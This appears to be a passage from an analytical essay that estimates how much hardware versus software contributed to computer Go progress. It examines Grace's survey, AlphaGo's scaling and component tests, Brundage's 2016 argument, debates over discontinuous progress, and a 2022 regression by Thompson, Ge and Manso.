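The reconstruction assumes that programs ran on typical hardware for their year, or at least on hardware that improved at the typical rate. Grace makes a similar assumption for the survey as a whole, writing that "we can often assume state-of-the-art hardware is being used". Her own evidence on Go gives some reason to doubt this. She could not readily find hardware information in the Ing records. On KGS, programmers could use any hardware they liked, and she notes that they tended to bring more impressive machines to more important competitions. Individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, among others, while university groups wrote MoGo and Fuego, so they probably did not all upgrade their computers on the same schedule.

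Pachi is an example of how much variation there could be within one year. Moving it from a desktop processor to a cluster added about seven and a half doublings of computing power, or 11 to 15 years of Moore's law, without requiring a new chip. Pachi gained two ranks, equal to two years of progress at Grace's rate.

An invented example shows the effect on a short record. A program gains four stones in four years, or 400 Elo at 100 a stone. If its author kept the same desktop throughout, hardware contributed nothing. If the author replaced it at the usual rate, computing power doubled 2 to 2.7 times and, at 100 Elo per doubling, contributed 50 to 67% of the gain. If the author also moved to a machine with eight times as many cores, that adds three doublings, and hardware should have contributed 500 to 567 Elo, more than the program gained. Even at 50 Elo per doubling, hardware's share would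 be 63 to 71%.

The same mistake matters less over a long period. Three unrecorded doublings add 300 Elo to hardware's part of a thirty-year total of 3,000, which raises its share by ten percentage points. But the long record depends on opinions about how strong old programs were, while the short records have proper ratings, so Grace had no series with reliable data on both strength and hardware.

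In chess, the Computer Chess Rating Lists test all their programs on equivalent hardware, so any gain comes from software. On the same hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 Elo above Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006. Grace used this as evidence against an older argument by the computer-chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn. In their account, each extra level of search that faster machines allowed between 1978 and 1989 corresponded to a 200-point gain by the best programs. That would leave software with almost no part in the progress, which Grace found implausible.

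The chess estimate is very uncertain. Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper takes a sixfold speed-up, so a gain of 200 Elo per level is 77 Elo per doubling of speed. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year, so hardware's share would be 77 to 103%. Chess forums usually put a doubling of processor speed at 60 Elo, which gives 60 to 80%. When the Swedish rating list changed computers in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 Elo to the doubled processor speed, after allowing for the extra cores and a new operating system, which gives 0 to 40%. She calls these estimates "very noisy", and half is roughly the middle of them.

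### Grace's cautions

Grace calls the survey "a collection of first glances" and, in the conclusion, preliminary. Her main worry is selection bias, because people write about algorithms that improved quickly and some authors have a reason to pick impressive examples. The physics data came from a document that appeared to argue for funding simulations. She advises readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, and to trust competitions planned in advance more than histories written afterwards. Tasks with a clear score may also improve faster than tasks without one, particularly if researchers use the score to guide their work.

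Go does fairly well by these standards. The Ing Challenge and the KGS tournaments were competitions, and spectacular programs were not the reason for choosing Go in 2013. Go may still be a poor guide to other problems. In the comments on the post releasing Grace's survey, one reader guessed that she had picked problems largely because their data were easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". Another thought chess and Go were unnatural choices, useful mainly for showing what happens when people put a lot of effort into one narrow problem.

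If selection makes a field's progress look faster than it was, the estimate of the total gain is too large. The hardware part doesn't change, because Grace calculates it separately, using Moore's law. All of the excess is therefore attributed to software, and hardware's share comes out too small.

Grace also suggested a better method, which was to run historical programs on modern hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) later did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, a pair of measurements that growth accounting lacks. The new solvers on old computers did at least as well as the old solvers on new ones, so they concluded that algorithms had contributed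 at least as much as hardware. They add that the two contributions cannot be separated entirely, because programmers write software to exploit new hardware features and engineers design hardware for particular algorithms.

### How others used the estimate

Hanson discussed a draft of the survey before it was published. He quoted its sentences on Go along with other evidence that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates, well within a factor of two. He found this odd because huge companies make hardware, while many small groups improve algorithms by copying one another, and he saw no obvious reason why the two rates should match.

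In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson considered several explanations and thought one fitted what he had heard about algorithm design. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on slow computers, so faster machines let researchers try more of them. He later suggested that people may also already know better algorithms that are worth using only on larger machines because they have a large fixed overhead. He concluded that governments should fund hardware research rather than algorithm research, because the algorithms will follow anyway, only a little later. Serial chips had stopped improving quickly while parallel hardware had not, so his theory also predicts that progress in algorithms should slow for serial chips but not for parallel hardware.

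If Hanson is right, "half hardware, half software" understates the effect of hardware, since some of the software gains would not exist without faster machines. Go programmers needed computing power to test their ideas. Baudiš and Gailly's 5,000 test games at Pachi's highest setting would have taken more than five years if played one after another. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the same point in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015): better hardware speeds up algorithmic progress by letting researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them. Neither he nor Hanson estimated the size of this effect, so the half-and-half estimate can't yet be adjusted for it.

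Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* also repeated the headline range, stating that algorithms contributed about 50 to 100% as much as hardware in the domains Grace analysed, but it left out the warnings about noisy data. AI Impacts gave the same range "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), and added that it had not recently examined the question itself. Hernandez and Brown passed on the advice to treat the figures as optimistic, but still concluded that hardware and algorithmic progress can be of similar size and that even a simple model of AI progress should consider both. They chose to extend the data on mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, because progress there was easy to measure.

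Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy, one of the best-known AI forecasts, also discusses Grace's survey. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the report treated computation as the main bottleneck. Cotra needed to know how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation required for a fixed task. In a section quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she wrote that she had chosen not to examine the survey in detail because most of it predated the boom in neural networks and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. She relied instead on the interpretation of Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, who thought the survey's six domains were consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months.

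In the Go reconstruction, software contributed 50 Elo a year if hardware doubled every 24 months, and 33 Elo a year if it doubled every 18. At 100 Elo per doubling, that is equivalent to doubling the computation every 24 or 36 months, respectively, which puts Go at the slow end of Christiano's range. The conversion is subject to all the uncertainties above. It also assumes that a software improvement saves the same fraction of computation at every level of play, but the tests of MoGo and Pachi suggest that it doesn't.

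Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then adjusted both sources towards slower progress because she expected narrow, well-measured problems to improve faster than AI in general. Astral Codex Ten puts the resulting assumption at about 30% a year, compared with 200% in later estimates, and attributes most of the forecast's error to this parameter. The survey contributed little to the error, since Cotra had put it aside, but the error shows the risk of applying a rate of software progress from one problem to another. The later estimates describe the training of leading AI models, while Grace's Go records describe game programs mostly written by a few people.

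Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), researchers at Epoch AI, cite the survey's 50 to 100% range as background for their own measurements in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They infer that algorithmic improvements "can be at least as important as hardware improvements" for many problems. This goes beyond the range, in which algorithms contribute at most as much as hardware. They had other evidence for the claim, including a large study of algorithm families, which had often improved at least as fast as Moore's law.

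Erdil and Besiroglu also explain why such estimates can be so unstable. Researchers often fix a level of performance and ask how much less computation a newer program needs to reach it. If the target is easy, old programs need only a little more computation to reach it, so the software gain looks small. If it is hard, they might need an almost unlimited amount, and software seems to explain nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the rate Hernandez and Brown measured could vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target. Go has the same problem, because a weak program whose gains shrink with each doubling of playouts may never match a stronger one.

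Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared software progress in several fields with Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, as in the Go reconstruction. For language models, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that is equivalent to 22,000 times more computation, although they did not observe a gain that large directly. Moore's law gives about 23 times over the same nine years, so hardware's share of the combined growth, measured in doublings, would be about a quarter. But companies also spent far more on training, and the computation they used grew about a million times. Counting that growth as hardware raises hardware's share to 58%, with the same estimate of software progress.

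## AlphaGo's hardware tests and Brundage's 2016 reading of them

Spending on computer Go jumped in 2015. Until then, individuals and small teams had written most of the strong programs and run them on desktops or small clusters. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by about twenty people at Google DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, by five games to nil. It used 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics processors, which do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster).

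*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports a scaling test, which ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and a component test, which removed parts of the program while keeping the hardware the same. Brundage (2016) used the scaling test to argue in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardware had played a "critical role" in the jump in playing strength. His essay came out the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

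### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server, and its best version predicted the human move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier network. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that an improved version of the policy network played against itself.

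Each simulation moves down the tree by choosing, at every position, the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong player might consider, and the bonus shrinks as results accumulate. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position with both the value network (*v*) and a playout (*z*), and combines the two as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*, with λ = 0.5.

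AlphaGo's policy network takes about 3 milliseconds per evaluation, 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds needed to choose one move in a playout. AlphaGo therefore runs the tree search and playouts on CPUs and the networks on GPUs. Earlier Monte Carlo programs did only the tree search and playouts.

### The scaling test

Silver and colleagues played versions of AlphaGo against each other at 2 seconds a move, varying the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and search threads (the processes that walk down the tree in parallel). The last column of the table, calculated from the ratings, gives the rating gain over the row above per doubling of whatever was increased. For the distributed versions, which ran on several machines, it counts doublings of GPUs.

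| What grew | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2203 | |
| Threads | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2393 | 190 |
| Threads | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2564 | 171 |
| Threads | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2665 | 101 |
| Threads | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2778 | 113 |
| Threads | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2867 | 89 |
| Threads | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 71 |
| (new start) | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 | |
| GPUs | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 557 |
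| GPUs | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| GPUs | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 40 |
| CPUs and GPUs, distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 | 16 |
| CPUs and GPUs, distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 | 176 |
| CPUs and GPUs, distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 94 |
| CPUs and GPUs, distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 42 |

The versions that vary the number of threads all have the same 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, so they don't test the effect of hardware. The single-thread version leaves most of the machine idle, which alone lowers its rating by 687 Elo. Only four of the single-machine versions differ in hardware, and only in the number of GPUs.

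Among those four, the gain per doubling falls from 557 Elo to 40. It falls further, to 16, when AlphaGo moves from one machine to several. That move involved three doublings of GPUs, and slightly more of CPUs, but added only 47 Elo, probably because the smallest distributed version had only 12 search threads and its machines had to exchange positions and results over a network. The gain per doubling then rises before shrinking again. From 8 GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained 278 Elo, or 54 per doubling, which is about half of Grace's figure for 2011 programs and close to what Pachi gained at its highest number of playouts.

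The individual differences between the largest versions are too noisy to trust. The 280-GPU version won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, with a margin of error from 39% to 67%, or from 78 Elo weaker to 123 Elo stronger. The 112-GPU version won 64% of its games against the 176-GPU version despite being rated 61 points lower, but there were too few games to rule out luck.

The 8-GPU version is rated 2890 and the 176-GPU version 3140 both in this test, at 2 seconds a move, and in DeepMind's tournament against other programs, at 5 seconds a move. Two and a half times the thinking time should have made some difference. Silver and colleagues do not explain the match, but both sets of results also show the same 77% score between the two versions, with the same margin of error, so they probably counted one set of games twice. Comparing a rating from the scaling test with a rival's rating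 from the tournament therefore mixes two time limits.

### Why one GPU was so weak

The bottom of AlphaGo's range depends heavily on the version with one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, about ten times the average gain per doubling above 8 GPUs.

A rough calculation from the speeds that Silver and colleagues report suggests that a single GPU was a bottleneck. Forty threads running about 1,000 playouts a second each finish some 80,000 playouts in 2 seconds. AlphaGo extends the tree past a position only after about 40 playouts have reached it (the program adjusts this number to suit the GPUs), so 80,000 playouts reach at least 2,000 different positions, and the value network has to evaluate each of them. Silver and colleagues give 3 milliseconds for one policy network evaluation in one place and 4.8 in another, and the value network is of similar size. The value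 network alone would then need 6 to 10 seconds of GPU time, but one GPU provides only 2. Three to five GPUs could keep up, which is about where the measured gains from adding GPUs fade.

The one-GPU machine's 48 CPUs thus produced positions much faster than its GPU could evaluate them, so AlphaGo chose most of its moves with little help from the networks. The version with one thread and eight GPUs had the opposite imbalance and almost the same rating. Part of the one-GPU machine's weakness may come from settings rather than hardware, since Silver and colleagues kept 40 threads when they varied the number of GPUs, and fewer threads might have worked better with one GPU.

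On this test, AlphaGo gained 987 Elo from its one-GPU version to its strongest version, an average of 121 per doubling of GPUs. From the two-GPU version, the gain was 430 Elo, or 60 per doubling. The first of the roughly eight doublings, from one GPU to two, accounts for more than half of the total gain.

### The component test

To test AlphaGo's components, Silver and colleagues switched parts of the program off while keeping the hardware at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and allowing 5 seconds a move.

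| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes | no | no (and no search) | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

Without a policy network, AlphaGo used a simpler set of patterns to choose which moves to explore. Together, the policy and value networks added 1,433 Elo to the version that had only playouts. The gain from each network depends on which is added first. The policy network added 959 Elo when it came first and 813 when the value network was already there.

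The best design also depended on the speed of the machine. Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against AlphaGo's own policy network. When used in the search, it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

Neither test gives hardware's share of the progress over earlier programs. The scaling test varied only AlphaGo's hardware, the component test varied only its software, and neither included an earlier program. Dividing AlphaGo's lead over a program such as Crazy Stone between hardware and software would require running Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's machines, or AlphaGo on Crazy Stone's. AlphaGo without its networks is not a substitute for an earlier program, because its rating of 1457 is 472 points below Crazy Stone's, even though it had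 48 CPUs and Crazy Stone had 32. DeepMind had put less handmade Go knowledge into its playouts than other programmers did, and relied on the search and the policy network to make up for it.

The two tests give a nearly complete set of four ratings for AlphaGo itself. The playouts-only version used no GPUs, so its rating is the same with one GPU as with eight.

| | Machine with 1 GPU | Machine with 8 GPUs |
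|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without networks | 1457 | 1457 |
| AlphaGo with networks | 2181 | 2890 |

The total gain is 1,433 Elo, and hardware's share depends on which improvement comes first. If the seven extra GPUs come first, they add nothing, because the program has no networks to run on them. If the networks come first, the GPUs add 709 Elo, or 49% of the total. That share is probably too high, because the one-GPU rating comes from games at 2 seconds a move and the others from games at 5.

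### The matches with rival programs

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best existing programs, at about 5 seconds a move. Each rival ran on a machine of the same specification and used as much of the hardware as it could.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | KGS rank | Elo | Wins for single-machine AlphaGo | Wins when the rival got four handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
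| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | | 3140 | 23% | |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | | 2890 | | |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 6 dan | 1929 | 100% | 77% |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 6 dan | 1888 | 99% | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 2 dan | 1298 | 100% | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 | 0 | | 1148 | 100% | |
| GNU Go | 1 | 0 | 5 kyu | 431 | 100% | |

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games, losing one to Zen. Such lopsided scores barely show the size of the gap, so the handicap games are more useful. DeepMind's handicap rules kept the usual compensation for White, which made four stones worth three free moves. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone that advantage and still won 77% of the time, so it was about four ranks stronger. The 961-point gap in their Elo ratings gives a similar estimate of 4.2 ranks, using Silver and colleagues' conversion of 230 Elo per KGS rank.

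The handicap games also show that self-play inflated the rating differences between versions of AlphaGo, as Baudiš and Gailly found with Pachi. When it gave Crazy Stone four stones, AlphaGo won 53% of games without its value network and 77% with it, a difference of 189 Elo. Against Zen, also with four stones, the difference was 192 Elo. But full AlphaGo won 95% of its games against AlphaGo without the value network, a difference of 512 Elo. Self-play had inflated Pachi's gain from a second processor core by nearly the same factor. All the games in the scaling test were between versions of AlphaGo, so if the same factor applies to them, hardware was worth well under half of what the scaling table suggests.

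### Brundage's argument

DeepMind's main comparison with other programs used the 8-GPU version of AlphaGo. Brundage pointed out that the 1-GPU version would be "only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen" on the same chart. It led Crazy Stone by 252 Elo and Zen by 293, which would mean winning 81% and 84% of games. These leads are much smaller than the 8-GPU version's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone, but each is slightly more than one KGS rank by DeepMind's conversion.

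The real gap was probably larger. The one-GPU version never played either rival, and its rating comes from games against other versions of AlphaGo. It had 2 seconds a move when the rivals had 5, and the bottleneck severely weakened it. If its 709-point deficit to the 8-GPU version shrank to about 260, by the same factor as the value network's gain, it would be roughly 500 to 700 Elo above Crazy Stone. In DeepMind's own ratings, the two-GPU version was 809 points above Crazy Stone.

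Brundage also argued that earlier programs had run on much less hardware. He could find none that used more than about 36 CPUs, whereas the largest AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In his view, comparing them meant comparing the best performance for a small budget with the best for a huge one. His facts are mostly right, except that Pachi had run on a large cluster. It gained only two KGS ranks from doing so, which suggests that older programs could not have done much with DeepMind's machines. Giving Crazy Stone 1,202 CPUs instead of 32 would be 5.2 doublings. That would add about 210 Elo at 40 per doubling, which is what Pachi gained on a cluster, or about 520 at 100 per doubling. Distributed AlphaGo was 1,211 Elo ahead, so extra CPUs would account for 17 to 43% of the gap. The GPUs would add nothing, because Crazy Stone did not use them.

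He also argued that the chart left out the newest rivals, which were already improving quickly by adding neural networks. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Darkfmcts3, by two Facebook researchers, had reached a solid 5 dan after gaining two or three ranks in a few months. DeepMind tested neither program. A 7 dan Zen would be one rank above the version in DeepMind's tournament, cutting AlphaGo's four-rank lead on a single machine by about a quarter. Brundage similarly wrote that the newer programs would reduce the gap slightly but not eliminate it.

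Darkfmcts3 is some evidence against the hardware explanation. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, though only 8 CPUs. Its KGS rank was one below that of Crazy Stone, which AlphaGo could beat while giving it a four-stone handicap. The comparison is imperfect because KGS ranks come from games with different opponents and time limits, the two programs divided their work between CPUs and GPUs differently, and Darkfmcts3, Facebook's program, was young. Brundage reports that, according to its programmers, it would have beaten a version of Zen in a KGS tournament game if not for a glitch. Even so, this is the closest thing to a comparison between two neural-network programs on similar hardware, and it favours AlphaGo's software.

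Brundage thought the best test would be to run Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equivalent hardware, but noted that nobody could because the program had gone offline. He also wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Without either test, he concluded that AlphaGo's gain over earlier programs on equal hardware was "probably some", but far less than the gain from the huge cluster. That comparison depends on using the one-GPU version as the baseline. DeepMind rated single-machine AlphaGo 961 points above Crazy Stone, and moving to the cluster added only 250.

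Brundage's last adjustments were for data and effort. AlphaGo had 160,000 KGS games by strong players to learn from, and its team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook. Brundage admitted that he had not checked what data other programs had used. He was right that data and effort matter, but growth accounting counts them as software, along with everything else that is not computation. Adjusting for them makes AlphaGo's algorithms look less impressive but does not change the hardware estimate.

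Brundage also overstated in the other direction when he wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing systems even without Monte Carlo tree search. The version that chose moves with the policy network alone was rated 1517, above Pachi but 412 points below Crazy Stone, and it won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The policy network that DeepMind improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the original, which would put it at about 1760, still below Crazy Stone. AlphaGo did beat every rival without playouts, but that version still used the tree search.

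Brundage never gives a percentage, but one can reconstruct what his reading implies by choosing a version of AlphaGo to represent "ordinary" hardware and crediting hardware with all the gains between that version and the distributed one. Distributed AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 1,211 Elo.

| AlphaGo version taken as ordinary hardware | Lead over Crazy Stone | Gained from more hardware | Hardware's share of the total |
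|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 252 | 959 | 79% |
| 2 GPUs | 809 | 402 | 33% |
| 4 GPUs | 921 | 290 | 24% |
| 8 GPUs | 961 | 250 | 21% |

Brundage chose the top row, but adding one GPU lowers hardware's share from four fifths to one third. No row truly matches Crazy Stone's machine, which had no GPUs. On such a machine AlphaGo would have had to run its networks on CPUs, and nobody has published how well it would have played. Without its networks, AlphaGo was rated below Crazy Stone.

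### The projection to 3500

Brundage then used the scaling test to forecast AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, who was rated around 3500. He plotted AlphaGo's Elo against its number of GPUs and extended the trend to the equivalent of five minutes' thinking per move, compared with 2 seconds in the test. The trend reached roughly Lee's level. He added that DeepMind was also improving the program, and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

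Five minutes is 150 times as long as 2 seconds, or 7.2 doublings. Starting from 3168, the rating of the largest version, AlphaGo would need to gain 46 Elo per doubling to reach 3500. Brundage assumed that the returns to hardware would stay about the same at higher levels of play. He acknowledged that they might not, but said that naive models are often better than no models. The forecast depends on which part of the scaling test the rate comes from. The upper two rows of the table extend a straight line fitted to Elo against doublings of GPUs, using the best version at each GPU count. The lower two rows start from 3168.

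| Source of the rate | Elo per doubling | Projected rating at five minutes a move |
|---|---|---|
| All GPU counts from 1 to 280 | 86 | 3830 |
| The same without the one-GPU version | 54 | 3540 |
| From 176 to 280 GPUs | 42 | 3470 |
| From 8 to 64 GPUs | 16 | 3280 |

The figure of five minutes a move was also too high. Each player had two hours in the match, plus some short extra periods. Over a game of 100 moves a side, that is a little over a minute a move, or about twice that if one counts AlphaGo's searching on its opponent's time. Correcting the figure removes one or two doublings, or 50 to 110 Elo at 54 Elo per doubling.

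The comparison between AlphaGo and human players is more uncertain. DeepMind fixed its rating scale to Fan Hui's professional rating of 2908 and linked AlphaGo to it through ten games against him, five formal and five informal. AlphaGo won eight. With so few games, its true lead over Fan Hui could have been anywhere from nothing to about 500 Elo, and every AlphaGo rating would move up or down with it.

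AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind rated the version that beat him at 3739. That is within the range of the projections above, but it does not test them, because DeepMind had retrained the networks and moved the program to Google's own neural-network chips in the five months between the matches. The rating therefore reflects both better software and different hardware.

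### Was it a break in the trend?

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage's essay was partly a reply to such reactions. He cited Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was one year off. Progress had slowed since then, and Brundage thought AlphaGo might have arrived a few years early. But he argued that progress by small teams with small machines was the wrong baseline for a project with a large team and enormous machines.

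AI Impacts, which published Grace's later work on Go, measures jumps in progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The investigation divides the size of a jump by the previous yearly rate of progress, subtracts the years that actually passed, and counts any result above ten years as a discontinuity. It covers 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, but Go is not one of them. Chess programs had no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

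Applying the method to Go gives a result near the threshold. Distributed AlphaGo was about five ranks ahead of Crazy Stone. At Grace's estimate of one stone a year, that lead is about five years of progress, which is not a discontinuity by this standard. If the slowdown that Brundage mentions had cut the rate to half a stone a year, the lead would be about ten years. In Elo, the lead is 1,211 points, or about twelve years at the round 100 points a year from the reconstruction of Grace's estimate. The result again depends on how much Elo a rank is worth.

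AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a claim that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several games with one method, was a discontinuity, but AI Impacts had not investigated it. The same page's argument about hardware fits AlphaGo better. If more hardware reliably brought large gains, people would already have bought it, so a sudden jump from hardware requires that the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly. This happened in Go, where hundreds of GPUs became useful almost as soon as the networks worked.

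Others have treated the jump as fact. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability, calls AlphaGo "a pretty big leap" after gradual improvement. A wiki page, *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* ("takeoff" here means the speed at which AI becomes very powerful), quotes an argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI methods, although its strength was far above the trend in Go. On this view, a small improvement in software can have a very large effect on strength. Brundage accepted a similar premise, that most of AlphaGo's ingredients already existed, and concluded that people should be less surprised. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued with Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, stressing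 that the new version was stronger and had a simpler design. It also needed much less hardware to play.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire defended the opposite emphasis on his blog. In the comments under *Artificial intelligence is mostly a matter of engineering?*, he wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do 11 billion arithmetic operations a second, while a single modern GPU could do about 7,000 billion. He estimated that AlphaGo had perhaps hundreds of thousands of times Deep Blue's computing power, and asked whether cleverer programmers could have won at Go on Deep Blue's hardware. By his figures, 176 GPUs have about 110,000 times Deep Blue's power, and the eight GPUs of the single-machine version have about 5,000 times. Both ratios overstate the difference, because the 11 billion leaves out the special chess chips that did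 most of Deep Blue's computing.

One commenter was surprised that the distributed version won only about 75% of its games against the single machine, considering how much hardware it had. Lemire answered that the comparison might be unfair, because both versions used networks from the same training, which had taken a great deal of computation. The scaling test does leave out the hardware used for training. Training occupied 50 GPUs for about three weeks on the human games, a day on self-play and a week on the value network, or some 1,450 GPU-days. Even the one-GPU version benefited from all of it.

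The case for software in the same thread rests on Monte Carlo tree search. A commenter called Benoit wrote that before Rémi Coulom made it work for Go in 2006, a programmer could have used Google's entire data centre without making noticeable progress. Lemire replied that Monte Carlo methods were decades old. Benoit agreed but insisted that using them to guide a tree search in Go was new.

Silver and colleagues support the case for software with measurements. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. They also found that one evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as the average of many playouts in which the improved policy network chose every move, and took 15,000 times less computation, a factor of nearly 14 doublings. This reduction applies to judging one position, not to a whole game, and it depended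 on training data from 30 million games the policy network had already played against itself.

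## The 2022 regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso

Brundage argued from tests of one program. Thompson, Ge and Manso instead fitted a regression to many Go programs to test whether those with more computing power were also stronger. Their 2022 paper also covers chess, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It has the same title as Araujo's thesis because both come from one project. Gabriel Manso is Gabriel Filipe Manso Araujo, who was in charge of the chess and Go data, and his thesis describes in more detail how he put them together.

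The Go regression has 104 observations from 1990 onwards, since the researchers found too little information about the machines of earlier programs. Each observation pairs a program's rating with the speed of its computer in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, a common measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. The fitted line is

rating = 1501 + 246 × log₁₀(speed in gigaflops)

where a gigaflop is a billion operations per second. A program on a machine ten times as fast was therefore 246 Elo stronger on average. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so it goes with 74 Elo. The slope has a standard error of 24, which puts it between about 200 and 290 with 95% confidence, and R² is 0.49. Two more fitted lines use the year in place of computing power. Ratings rose by 84 Elo a year "from the 1970s until today". Since 1990 computing power grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude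 a year, or a doubling every year, because 10^0.3 is 2.

Thompson, Ge and Manso write in their abstract that computing power "explains 49%-94% of the performance improvements" in the five fields. The 49% figure is for Go. MIT News also reported the range as a share of improvements. Growth accounting with the paper's own slope and growth rates instead gives 88% for Go.

### How Araujo made the data

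Few sources gave a rating for a program. They usually reported the result of a game, along with the human's rank and the number of handicap stones. Araujo wrote a formula to convert these reports into ranks. It apparently numbers the ranks upwards from 30 kyu, so that 1 kyu is 30, 1 dan is 31 and 6 dan is 36, and then subtracts the handicap from the human's number. For professionals it first divides the part above 36 by four, because the eight steps between professional grades are worth only about two stones. Araujo then converted the rank to a rating on the European Go Federation's scale, where one amateur rank is 100 points.

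His main source was a list of games between people and programs on Nick Wedd's website. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the leading program, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each of whom gave it 11 stones. Wedd counts the trainees as 6 dan, so the formula gives 36 − 11 = 25, which is 6 kyu, or 1500 on the European scale. Handtalk won two of the three games, but the formula does not use the results, so it would have received the same 1500 for losing all three.

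Wedd uses the games more cautiously. In computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, he treats a win as making it only "slightly improbable" that the program was more than a stone weaker than the handicap implies, and a loss as making it slightly improbable that it was more than a stone stronger. He also leaves out games with 18 or more handicap stones. Araujo mentions a 29-stone handicap in 1998. Even if the human was a top professional, Araujo's formula would put that program at about 22 kyu, which is below the bottom of the European scale and about 16 ranks below Handtalk a year earlier. If the regression includes this game, the method has given it a very bad data point.

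Wedd also warns that the humans' ranks come from national and server systems that differ considerably. Such errors scatter the ratings around the line and lower R², but they do not change the line's slope unless they are larger at one end.

The ratings of the strongest programs introduce an error because they come from different scales. The European scale stops at 2940 points, the rating of a 9-dan professional, so for programs at that level Araujo used the Elo ratings their developers reported, where available. Thompson, Ge and Manso list AlphaGo Zero at 5135, which is on DeepMind's own Elo scale. On the European scale, its lead of 2,195 points over a 9-dan professional would equal 22 handicap stones. Thompson, Ge and Manso also compare it with the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3800, a rating that must come from a third scale.

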